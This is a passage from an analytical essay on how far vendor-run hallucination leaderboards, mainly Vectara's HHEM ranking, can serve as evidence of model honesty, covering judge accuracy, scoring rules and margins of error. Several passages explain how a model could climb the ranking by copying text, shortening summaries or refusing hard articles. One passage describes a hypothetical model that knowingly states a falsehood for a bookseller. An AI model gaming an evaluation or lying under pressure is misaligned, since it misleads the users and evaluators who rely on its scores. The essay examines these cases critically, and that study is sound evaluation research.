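# How far single-vendor hallucination leaderboards can be trusted as evidence about model honesty

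## What is a hallucination leaderboard, and what would it have to show about honesty?

A hallucination leaderboard is a public ranking of AI language models by how often they hallucinate, meaning they produce content that is false or not supported by the text they were given. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting likely next words, and their wrong answers can sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. The companies that publish leaderboards give many models the same tasks, grade the results with software and report each model's performance as a percentage. Developers consult these percentages when they choose a model, but other readers often treat them as a broader measure of how truthful or honest a model is.

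A well-known case shows why the word "hallucination" needs to be used carefully. In February 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats the episode as typical of AI hallucination, describing it as a confident falsehood that nobody intended. But the system's claim about the bees, though false, matched its source.

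### Two meanings of hallucination

In its older sense, a hallucination is output that departs from a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if the addition is correct. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to cover false claims about the world as well.

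A hallucination can be a failure of faithfulness or of factuality. An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text supplied to the model, whether or not that text is true. It is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. An output can satisfy one and fail the other, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies question answering might not, because it is true.

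Liu and colleagues propose that designers of hallucination tests should state three things: what counts as the true world for the test, how much of that world the model is shown, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In a summarization test, the document is the whole world, the model is shown all of it, and the document takes precedence over outside knowledge. In a quiz answered from memory, the world is the real one, the model is shown only the question, and the official record takes precedence.

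Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count only output that conflicts with the input or with the model's training data, so a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the term to errors that the model states confidently. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

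Some leaderboards count claims that the supplied text doesn't support as hallucinations, while others count claims that are false about the world. The meaning of "hallucination rate" therefore depends on the procedure used to measure it.

### Honesty is something else again

Faithfulness and factuality both compare an output with something outside the model, while honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what it asserts. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which draws on a 2021 paper by Evans and colleagues, distinguishes truthfulness, which requires assertions to match the facts, from honesty, which requires them to match the model's own beliefs. A model can therefore fail at truthfulness because it lacks ability or because it is dishonest, and checking its answers against the facts will not show which.

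Suppose someone asks three models who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023. The winner was Jon Fosse.

- One model answers Haruki Murakami, and gives the same name however the question is worded. This is a sincere mistake: wrong, and honest.
- Another has retained nothing about that year's prize. It picks Fosse from a handful of plausible novelists and states the name flatly. This is a lucky guess: right, but not something the model had grounds to assert.
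- The last model names Fosse whenever the question is neutral. Then a bookseller with unsold Murakami novels asks it for advertising copy, and it writes that Murakami won. This is a knowing falsehood.

A marker with an answer key gives the lucky guess full credit and scores the sincere mistake and the knowing falsehood identically.

Telling those two apart requires evidence of what the model takes to be true, which is hard to get. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working substitute. It treats the answer a model gives consistently, when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another one, as the model's belief. It defines lying as making a statement that departs from that belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. It leaves open whether models believe things in the human sense. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*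 (2025), honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true, if anything.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy are correct. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know, which is what the model that made the lucky guess should have done. How a test scores abstention matters because, as Bang and colleagues point out, a simple count of correct answers treats a refusal and an invented answer as the same failure.

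Some writers count calibration and abstention as part of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the most widely accepted definitions rest on self-knowledge, meaning that a model recognizes what it does and does not know, and self-expression, meaning that it conveys this faithfully. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". That definition seems too broad here. If accuracy is part of honesty, then every additional fact a model learns makes it more honest, and a factual quiz measures honesty by definition. Under the narrower sense, asserting what one takes to be true and not asserting what one takes to be false, whether such a quiz measures honesty remains an open question. The narrower sense is also closer to what people ordinarily mean by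 honesty.

### The main leaderboards and who runs them

Most hallucination leaderboards use one of two designs. In a summarization test, the model summarizes a supplied text and software checks the summary against that text. In a recall test, the model answers factual questions from memory and software checks the answers against a key. The software is usually a judge model, an AI model that classifies another model's output as correct or hallucinated.

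Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI applications that use a customer's own documents, has run the best-known summarization leaderboard since 2023. The leaderboard ranks models using the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of them Vectara employees. Vectara also sells access to HHEM, along with a tool that corrects hallucinations.

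The leading test of recall is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident, and a Google model grades the answers. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks models separately by accuracy, hallucination rate and a net score that combines right and wrong answers.

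Galileo, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, published a Hallucination Index. The July 2024 edition ranked 22 models, according to AIwire's *Galileo Releases New Hallucination Index Revealing Growing Intensity in LLM Arms Race* (2024). The index scores "context adherence", another name for faithfulness. According to Galileo's *Methodology*, the judge is a GPT model that the company queries several times about each response. Lin announced in *Splunk Observability + Galileo* that Cisco has since bought Galileo and is building its technology into Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business.

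Google DeepMind's FACTS is broader than the others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) averages a model's accuracy over four kinds of task: answering from a supplied document, answering from memory, answering with a web search tool, and answering questions about images. The headline figure is therefore the share of good responses, not a hallucination rate. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, runs the tests, holds the private questions and hosts the results (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025).

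A single-vendor leaderboard is a public ranking in which one company controls the questions, judge and published results. Vectara's fits this definition most closely, since the articles are not public, the prompt is Vectara's own and the judge is one of its products. The others fit a little less closely. Artificial Analysis uses a grader from Google, but it chose that grader and wrote the grading instructions. Galileo mixed four public datasets with two proprietary ones. DeepMind and Kaggle divide the work on FACTS, but both belong to Google, whose Gemini models appear in the ranking.

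All four keep some of their test material private, so outsiders can't rerun a published ranking in full and have to take part of the result on trust. Withholding material is reasonable because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Cheng and colleagues keep part of their set private to limit this.

### Why a good rank looks like honesty

Some of the confusion starts with the publishers. Vectara introduces its leaderboard as a tool for "tracking and comparing the factuality of large language models", but the procedure compares summaries with passages and does not check whether the passages are true. Researchers similarly mostly report benchmark results as if these were synonymous with a model's capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). This mistake is even easier to make with honesty because, as *Prioritization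 First, Principles Second* (2025) observes, writers on AI often equate honesty with accuracy and the absence of hallucination.

Ren and colleagues think developers make this mistake too. They cite Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide accurate and factual information. They connect the error to "safetywashing", which means presenting improved capabilities as evidence of safer or more trustworthy behaviour. A company has an interest in treating accuracy as honesty, since accuracy tends to rise as models improve anyway.

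The inference has some basis, though. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) suggests that language models generally do not give incorrect information when they "know" the correct answer, unless prompted or trained to do so. It also supposes that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question more often comes from making something up than from a false belief. If both points hold, a high rate of confident wrong answers is evidence of bluffing, which is at least closely related to dishonesty. However, the paper offers these as simplifying assumptions about the models of 2023. The exception for prompting and training is also a large one, because it covers models under pressure to say something false, which is when honesty counts.

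### Four tests for a leaderboard

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because personality traits can't be observed directly. The designer of a personality test has to argue that the answers reflect the trait and not something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it excluded rankings that companies publish on their own websites.

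For a hallucination leaderboard, the general idea comes down to four tests.

1. **Does the score match human judgement?** The judge model stands in for a careful reader with the source or the answer key at hand. If careful readers often disagree with it, some of the published rate is the judge's error and not the model's.
2. **Does the score survive a change of procedure?** Someone might swap the judge, reword the prompt or let the model reason for longer before it answers. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to minor variations in prompts. A ranking that reshuffles after such a change describes the procedure at least as much as the models.
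3. **Does the score agree with other tests of the same property?** Psychologists call this convergent validity. The words "same property" matter here, because a model that summarizes a document well may still recall facts badly, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A summarization ranking and a recall ranking can disagree without either being faulty. The disagreement is a problem for a reader who took both as measures of honesty.
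4. **Does the score separate honesty from mere competence?** This is a matter of discriminant validity, the requirement that a test should not track some other trait instead. A leaderboard fails it if a model can climb simply by learning more facts or reading more carefully, while remaining just as ready to assert what it takes to be false.

How much a leaderboard has to show depends on the claim it is used to support. A buyer who wants a model that adds little to the documents it summarizes needs only a score that human readers confirm and that holds up under the buyer's own prompts. To use the same score as evidence that one model is more honest than another, the leaderboard has to pass all four tests.

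## How does a summarization leaderboard produce its hallucination rate?

Vectara ranks models on summaries because a summary can be checked against its source text. For an open question, an outsider seldom knows what the model saw in training, and a judge able to catch every false answer without a reference would need to know almost everything. Vectara gave this reasoning on the leaderboard's project page, which Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, an entry in an index of open-source software, reproduces as it stood in August 2025. The company also called the summarization rate "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". The argument about checking is sound, but it doesn't show that a model that summarizes faithfully will answer truthfully elsewhere, and the rules of the test make faithfulness diverge from truthfulness.

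### From an article to a percentage

The test gives each model an article and a fixed prompt. Under Vectara's current prompt, the model must write a concise, factual summary using only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or adding its own knowledge. The summary must keep the passage's tone, have no preamble and be no longer than 20% of the passage. If the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or too thin to summarize, the model should reply only "I am unable to summarize this text."

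Few people would give a human assistant rules this strict. If an article reports that a meeting began at nine and lasted two hours, a summary saying it ended at eleven breaks the rules because it contains an inference, though hardly any reader would mind. The rules also ban outside knowledge, so a model summarizing the April Fool's story about bees may not add that the story was a joke.

HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, then compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means closer agreement. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. The summary hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated summaries divided by the number of articles the model summarized. If 700 of a model's 7,000 summaries score below 0.5, its rate is 10%.

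A cut-off discards information, since a summary that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), an outside study that also graded summaries with HHEM, reported both the share of summaries above 0.5 and a hallucination score equal to one minus the average HHEM score. These two measures can rank models differently. If every summary by one model scored 0.6, its hallucination rate would be zero by Vectara's rule and 40% by the average. If another model had perfect scores on nine summaries in ten and a zero on the tenth, its rate would be 10% by either measure, so it would rank below the first model by Vectara's rule but above it by the average. How much this matters in practice depends on how many real summaries score near the middle.

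The rate also counts summaries rather than individual errors, so a summary with one wrong date raises it as much as one that is mostly invented.

Vectara also publishes two figures needed to interpret the hallucination rate: the answer rate, which is the percentage of articles the model properly summarized instead of refusing, and the average summary length in words.

### Harder articles, higher rates

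Until late 2025, Vectara used about 1,000 short texts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail among the sources and gives a median length of about 217 words. A quarter of the texts had 42 words or fewer. All but one of the models on the August 2025 list wrote summaries that were longer than that on average, so many of the texts contained hardly anything to condense.

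In August 2025, 25 models on Vectara's leaderboard had hallucination rates below 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 1.4%, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1.9%, a difference of five summaries across 1,000 articles. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, had 3.7%, slightly better than the 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's largest models. Vectara acknowledged that models had bunched together at the top and that the leaderboard was becoming less able to distinguish them.

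In November 2025 Vectara switched to a new set of over 7,700 articles, the longest of which is 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project, gives the range as 50 to 24,000 words. The articles cover technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara classed 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a journalist's account of having panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a passage from a technical manual explaining how the signals on a chip's input pins determine the way a device starts up.

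Rates rose, but very unevenly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, led with 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released and whose reasoning Vectara praised as top of the line, had 13.6% and missed the top 25. Several models appeared on both versions of the leaderboard:

| Model | Old articles (August 2025) | New articles (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
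| GPT-5 | 1.4% at the high reasoning setting, 4.9% at the minimal one | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, was half a point ahead of Flash-Lite on the old articles but more than six points behind it on the new ones.

Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and more difficult articles. Its own breakdown supports this, since models hallucinated more on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones and, in general, more on long articles than on short ones. But Vectara rewrote the prompt at the same time, and it also updated the judge at some point. The project page names HHEM-2.1 as the judge in August 2025, while DEV.co names HHEM-2.3 in May 2026. Sources also differ on which HHEM-2.1 was used in 2025. The project page specifies Vectara's commercial version, while Tamber and colleagues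 specify the free, open one. The published figures therefore don't show how much of GPT-5's rise came from the articles alone. If a model's rate goes from 2% to 10% between the two versions, the increase reflects a change in the test and perhaps no change in the model.

The November figures are the standings at launch. Vectara was still updating the project in May 2026, so the top rankings may well have changed since.

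### Longer summaries collect more errors

Vectara flags a whole summary however many claims it contains, which puts models that write more at a disadvantage. Suppose each claim in a summary has the same small chance *e* of being unsupported, the errors are independent of each other, and the judge flags every summary that contains at least one. The chance that the judge flags a summary of *n* claims is then

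1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per claim, the judge flags a 5-claim summary 4.9% of the time and a 15-claim summary 14% of the time. A model that writes 15-claim summaries therefore has nearly three times the hallucination rate of one that writes 5-claim summaries, even though both have the same error rate per claim. To match the 4.9% rate, the model writing 15 claims would have to cut its errors to about one claim in 300.

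The formula is a simplification. Errors in real summaries probably cluster in difficult passages, and HHEM's single score for a summary may not reflect every error. Longer summaries are still likely to have higher rates, and the August 2025 list gives some idea of the size of the effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words per summary and had a rate of 0.7%. Claude Opus 4 averaged 110 words and had a rate of 4.8%, about seven times as high. Dividing each rate by average length reduces the gap to about four times, so length may explain some of the difference between these models but leaves much of it unexplained. Other entries don't fit the pattern. GPT-5 at its high setting averaged 96 words but had a rate of only 1.4%, while Flan-T5-large, an old Google model, averaged 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%.

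Summary length probably matters more on the new articles, because the prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length. The limit is 10 words for a 50-word text and 4,800 words for a 24,000-word text. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary with 50 claims would have about a 40% chance of containing an error. Part of the increase in hallucination that Vectara finds on longer articles could therefore come from longer summaries, even if models made no more mistakes per claim. Reporting errors per claim or per hundred words would separate the difficulty of long articles from the effect of summary length.

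Vectara's scoring steps also set no minimum summary length and include no penalty for exceeding the limit, and models differ in how well they follow such instructions. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, summaries ranged from a single word to 904 words, and larger Qwen2.5 models kept to the length limits better than smaller ones. A developer who wanted a better rank could train a model to write shorter summaries.

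### A model that copies would score perfectly

Copying sentences from the article is an even safer tactic, because it adds nothing that the article doesn't support and so leaves no hallucinations for a judge to find. Vectara's older prompt asked for a summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The current prompt drops that phrase, so a model that copied only the opening sentence of a long article would obey every rule on the list.

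Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could technically avoid hallucination by copying part or all of an article, but argue that the test is worth running anyway because models still hallucinate in summaries in practice. This argument has some merit, since the leading models' rates should be close to zero if they were merely copying, and the lowest rate on the new articles was 3.3%.

Some models may copy more than others, but none of the figures that Vectara publishes for each model measures how much of a summary repeats the article word for word. A model that stays close to the source's wording is less likely to introduce an error than one that rewrites a legal or medical text for a lay reader, and it may rank higher for that reason alone.

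Tamber and colleagues treat a summary's usefulness as largely separate from its faithfulness. That is reasonable for a buyer who can judge usefulness independently and may be happy with a dull summary that adds nothing. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants evidence about honesty. A model can copy a sentence without taking any view of whether the sentence is true, so a perfect score earned by copying would not be evidence of honesty.

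### Refusing hard articles lowers the rate

Vectara leaves refusals out of the calculation, reasoning that a model that declines to summarize has not hallucinated. A model therefore gets a lower hallucination rate if it declines the articles it would have got wrong.

If a model summarizes 800 easy articles and 200 hard ones, and hallucinates in 5% of the easy summaries and 30% of the hard ones, it produces 40 bad summaries of easy articles and 60 of hard ones. That is 100 out of 1,000, a hallucination rate of 10.0%. If the model refused 50 of the hard articles, it would avoid 15 bad summaries, on average, leaving 85 out of 950. Its hallucination rate would fall to 8.9%, with an answer rate of 95%.

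The model moves up the ranking without becoming any better at summarizing, and its user now gets 865 clean summaries instead of 900. The gain depends on which articles it refuses. If it refused 50 easy ones instead, its hallucination rate would rise to about 10.3%.

Vectara anticipates this tactic and points to the answer rate as the safeguard, because refusing difficult articles lowers it. The company's chart of the top 25 models at launch included only those with answer rates of at least 95%, a threshold the model in the example would just meet. A reader can make a stricter comparison by multiplying the answer rate by the share of summaries that HHEM passed, which gives the share of all articles that produced a passing summary. By that measure, the model drops from 90% to 86.5% when it starts refusing.

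Some refusals follow the prompt's instruction to decline when a text is unreadable or insufficient. Others come from content filters rather than the model's judgement. According to the project page, certain words in the old articles triggered these filters, even though Vectara had sent no illicit material. The hallucination rate treats both kinds of refusal the same as attempts to dodge the test.

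The same page describes another way of handling refusals on the old articles. Vectara computed every model's rate on only the 831 texts, out of 1,000, that all the models had summarized. No model gains by skipping hard texts that its rivals attempt, but each refusal removes a text from every model's test. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) quotes a note from Vectara that GPT-4 Turbo looked comparable to GPT-4 on the shared texts but was about 0.3 points worse on the full set, which both models had summarized. Removing the texts that other models refused had hidden this difference.

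This description seems to have been out of date by August 2025. That month's list gives GPT-4o a rate of 1.5%, but no whole number of summaries out of 831 rounds to that figure, since 12 would be 1.4% and 13 would be 1.6%. Vectara had apparently begun dividing by a different number without revising the explanation.

It is also unclear how Vectara now recognizes a refusal. Tamber and colleagues report that, on the old articles, any reply of five words or fewer counted as a refusal. The current prompt prescribes a seven-word refusal, which the old rule would miss, and Vectara's announcement does not give a new rule.

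### How much of a gap is chance?

Any set of articles is a sample, and a model may be lucky or unlucky in the articles it gets. For a rate *p* measured on *n* articles, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

GPT-4o's rate of 1.5% on 1,000 articles has a margin of about ±0.75 points, so if Vectara had drawn other articles of the same kind, the rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.75% to 2.25%. Of the 25 models below 2% in August 2025, 23 fall within that range, including GPT-4o. The order of those 23 was therefore weak evidence about which of them hallucinated less. Because all the models summarize largely the same articles, a direct comparison of two models can be somewhat more precise than their separate margins suggest, but a lead of 0.1 points on 1,000 articles is still a difference of only one summary.

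The new set has a much smaller margin of error. For a rate of 10% on 7,700 articles, the margin is just under ±0.7 points. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro is about fifteen times that margin, so chance in the selection of articles cannot explain it.

The larger set of articles, which Vectara presents as making its evaluations "highly reliable", reduces random error but not systematic error. If the judge wrongly flags 3 out of every 100 clean summaries, adding articles will only measure the inflated hallucination rate more precisely. Nor will it correct for a prompt that suits some models better than others, or a scoring rule that favours short summaries. On the new leaderboard, these systematic errors are a larger source of uncertainty than chance, and the margin of ±0.7 points does not include them.

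## Can the judge model be trusted?

Checking one model's 7,700 summaries by hand would take a person about 32 working weeks at ten minutes a summary. Vectara uses HHEM to check them instead. The accuracy of the published hallucination rate depends on how often HHEM misses hallucinations and how often it flags summaries that have none.

### Trained detectors and prompted judges

HHEM is a classifier, a fairly small neural network trained for one task. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Vectara built the first version from DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model already trained in natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another), and trained it further on summaries. The resulting model reads the source and the summary together and outputs the probability that they agree. That first version had 184 million parameters, the adjustable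 numbers inside a network, according to Vectara's *Cut the Bull*. Chatbots have billions of parameters. HHEM doesn't explain its scores, so a user who sees 0.3 has to find the faulty sentence alone.

The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. The model receives the source, the summary and written instructions on what counts as a hallucination, and it writes out an assessment and a verdict. (AA-Omniscience's grader is also a prompted model, but it has an answer key to compare with.)

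Tamber and colleagues give an example of such an assessment. A news article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant described the plant's product as "reportedly carcinogenic". A summary by xAI's Grok-3 called the product carcinogenic, and the judge flagged the missing "reportedly". The summary also said the plant had been relocated from Xiamen, and the judge objected that the article said only that it had been planned for Xiamen. The first objection is a good one, but the second is debatable because the article later says the local government had to "relocate the factory".

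A prompted judge shows its reasoning, so a reader can dispute it, but a classifier is faster and cheaper. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, HHEM processed a set of question-answering examples in 10 minutes, while a method that queries a language model step by step took about 8 hours. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* adds that a language model judging the output of a similar model may produce an "echo chamber". That worry is reasonable, but a classifier also has blind spots, which come from its training examples.

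To compare judges, researchers collect summaries that people have already labelled and measure how often each judge's verdicts match the labels. Plain accuracy is a poor measure. If 5% of summaries contain hallucinations, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate but catches none of them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated summaries the judge flags and the share of clean ones it passes. A judge that passes everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

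Tamber and colleagues ran many judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a few of them, in per cent. The prompted models all used the same prompt.

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (classifier, 110 million parameters) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (classifier, 7 billion) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
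| Qwen-2.5 7B (prompted) | 72.8 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 53.4 | 65.7 |
| o3-mini-high (prompted) | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o had the highest average in the comparison, at 77.4%. HHEM averaged 65.8%, which is good for its size and matches a prompted model about sixty times larger. But that score is closer to chance (50%) than to perfect, and this version of HHEM may be the one used to score the old leaderboard.

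### FaithBench and the hard cases

Every judge in the table did worst on FaithBench. A group that included several Vectara employees released this dataset in 2024, using articles from Vectara's leaderboard. Eleven annotators marked hallucinations in summaries by ten models from eight families. The original comparison of these models used 66 passages that all ten had summarized. The best detectors scored near 50%.

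The group picked articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, disagreed most often. When four detectors split two against two over a summary, two of them must be wrong. A score near 50% for the detectors used in the selection is therefore partly a result of that selection, and it is weak evidence of how HHEM handles an ordinary article. But the selection doesn't fully explain the low scores. AlignScore-large, a classifier that wasn't used to pick the articles, scored only 50.3% in Tamber and colleagues' tests, and the best prompted judge, o3-mini-high with a different prompt from the one in the table, scored 68.8%.

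On FaithBench's difficult texts, almost all of HHEM's errors were also missed hallucinations rather than false alarms. Tamber and colleagues tested it on 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and 203 clean ones. They report balanced accuracy and an F1 score, which combines missed hallucinations and false alarms differently. Only one pair of error rates fits both figures, and it implies that HHEM-2.1-Open flagged about 5 of the clean summaries and about 30 of the bad ones, missing more than nine in ten.

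The same detector did much better on FaithBench, at 66.7%, when a language model first split each summary into separate claims and the detector scored them one at a time. Some of that improvement may come from how the articles were chosen, since claim-by-claim scoring improved HHEM's results only slightly on RAGTruth and worsened them on the other two datasets. The improvement still suggests that scoring a whole summary at once, as the leaderboard does, can miss a single false detail.

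### The human labels have errors too

All of these percentages depend on the human labels being correct. FaithBench's annotators did not always agree, and they agreed poorly on two categories, questionable cases and benign hallucinations (true or reasonable additions that are not in the article). Tamber and colleagues left both categories out of their main test and noticed some clear mistakes among the remaining labels.

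A subtler problem affects datasets in which annotators give each summary a single label. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but annotators seem to pass summaries that are mostly right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge every sentence in four datasets, then compared the human labels with two ways of combining the sentence verdicts, the strict rule and a simple average. On two of the datasets, the human labels followed the average more closely whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this held for three of the five models.

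Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that humans had passed but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. These made up 40% of the summaries humans had passed in one portion of AggreFact, but only 2% in another. An annotator rechecked a sample of the sentences that all five models had flagged and found that 22 of the 28 from the first portion were unsupported.

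A strict judge therefore scores lower on such datasets when it catches errors that the annotators missed, and some of the gap between 77% and 100% in the table may be due to annotator mistakes. This should affect FaithBench less, since its annotators had to mark the exact words at fault. The problem affects HHEM's training as well as its score, because a classifier trained on lenient labels will learn to be lenient.

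### A judge that sees worked examples

FaithJudge is an attempt by Vectara and the University of Waterloo to build a better judge. Tamber and colleagues give a prompted judge the article, the new summary, and other models' summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. These examples show the judge which details of the article models tend to get wrong. To test the method on FaithBench, the researchers had it judge each summary using the other nine summaries of the same article as examples.

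Adding examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy as a judge from 68.8% to 84.0%. With more examples, the judge caught more of the hallucinated summaries and became only slightly less accurate on clean ones.

The method is hard to scale, though. Annotating ten summaries for each of the 7,700 articles on Vectara's new leaderboard would mean annotating 77,000 in total. The FaithJudge leaderboard, which Vectara runs alongside the main one, instead uses 72 FaithBench articles and 439 items from RAGTruth. Vectara deserves some credit, since its own staff published most of the evidence that HHEM is a weak judge of hard cases.

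### Sixteen inversions, or five or six?

A judge can misjudge many summaries and still rank the models correctly. A rank inversion is a pair of models that two rankings put in opposite order. Ten models make 45 pairs, so two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of them, 22 or 23.

Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of the ten FaithBench models. Vectara's HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models (36%) differently from the human labels, which is only modestly better than chance. FaithJudge ordered 6 pairs differently. However, the ranking table in the original FaithBench release shows only about 5 or 6 such disagreements between the HHEM leaderboard and the human labels, and FaithBench's creators called the two rankings broadly aligned.

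Part of the explanation may be how each group combined the annotators' labels. In the original release, each summary got the worst label that any annotator had chosen. Tamber and colleagues used the most severe label that a majority supported, and their count of 16 covers unwanted, benign and questionable hallucinations together. They also used 75 articles, while the first comparison used 66. Vectara updates the leaderboard continually and has scored it with several versions of HHEM, so the two groups may also have used different standings. The published figures don't separate these causes, but they do show that a count of inversions can triple without any change in the ten models.

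The comparison of 16 with 6 is also unfair to HHEM. The human and FaithJudge rankings come from the same 75 difficult articles, while the HHEM ranking comes from the whole leaderboard, about 1,000 mostly easier texts. A model might do well on ordinary news and badly on FaithBench, in which case even a perfect judge would produce inversions. FaithJudge also has an advantage because the annotators who labelled its examples produced the ranking it is measured against. With only 75 articles, the margin of error for a model that hallucinates on half of them is about ±11 points, so neighbouring models could swap places by chance.

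So the 16 inversions are a reason for doubt about the old leaderboard, but they are not a measurement of HHEM's errors.

### The current version of HHEM

Vectara now uses the commercial HHEM-2.3. *Hallucination Detection*, an undated Vectara article, compares it with HHEM-2.1-Open. On summaries from RAGTruth, the open version caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated responses in any length group, while HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8%. On two sets of transcripts from TofuEval, which Vectara considers more difficult, HHEM-2.3's balanced accuracy ranged from about 78% to 86%.

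This is a big improvement, and it would put HHEM-2.3 level with or ahead of the best prompted judges. However, no one outside Vectara appears to have published a test of it, and the company's choice of data leaves some doubts.

RAGTruth is one of them. Tamber and colleagues note that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on RAGTruth's training examples. If HHEM-2.3 was too, the test resembles its training data. The labels are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. Even if the second annotators were much stricter, HHEM-2.3's 75.8% is a share of only the errors that the first annotators noticed, which may be the more obvious ones.

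Length is a bigger concern. Vectara reports that HHEM-2.3 holds up on longer texts where the open version falters, but it counts TofuEval texts as longer once they pass 4,608 characters, which is well under a thousand words. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives TofuEval's range as 746 to about 1,300 tokens. Articles on the new leaderboard run to 32,000 tokens. Other detectors get worse well before that length. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five on a new dataset, and their F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by between 0.09 and 0.23 once the source text passed 5,000 characters. HHEM-2.3 may well do better than those five, but nobody seems to have published evidence of how it performs on texts of 10,000 words.

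The same study gives a reason to be cautious about high scores for any detector. All five detectors scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, a dataset whose hallucinations ChatGPT was prompted to write, but below 0.7 on hallucinations that models had produced naturally. Errors written on request are probably easier to detect than the ones a leaderboard has to catch. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* used HaluEval questions to test HHEM, which averaged 76.9%.

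### What the errors do to a published rate

Suppose a judge catches a share *s* of the bad summaries and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones. A model whose true hallucination rate is *p* then gets a published rate of

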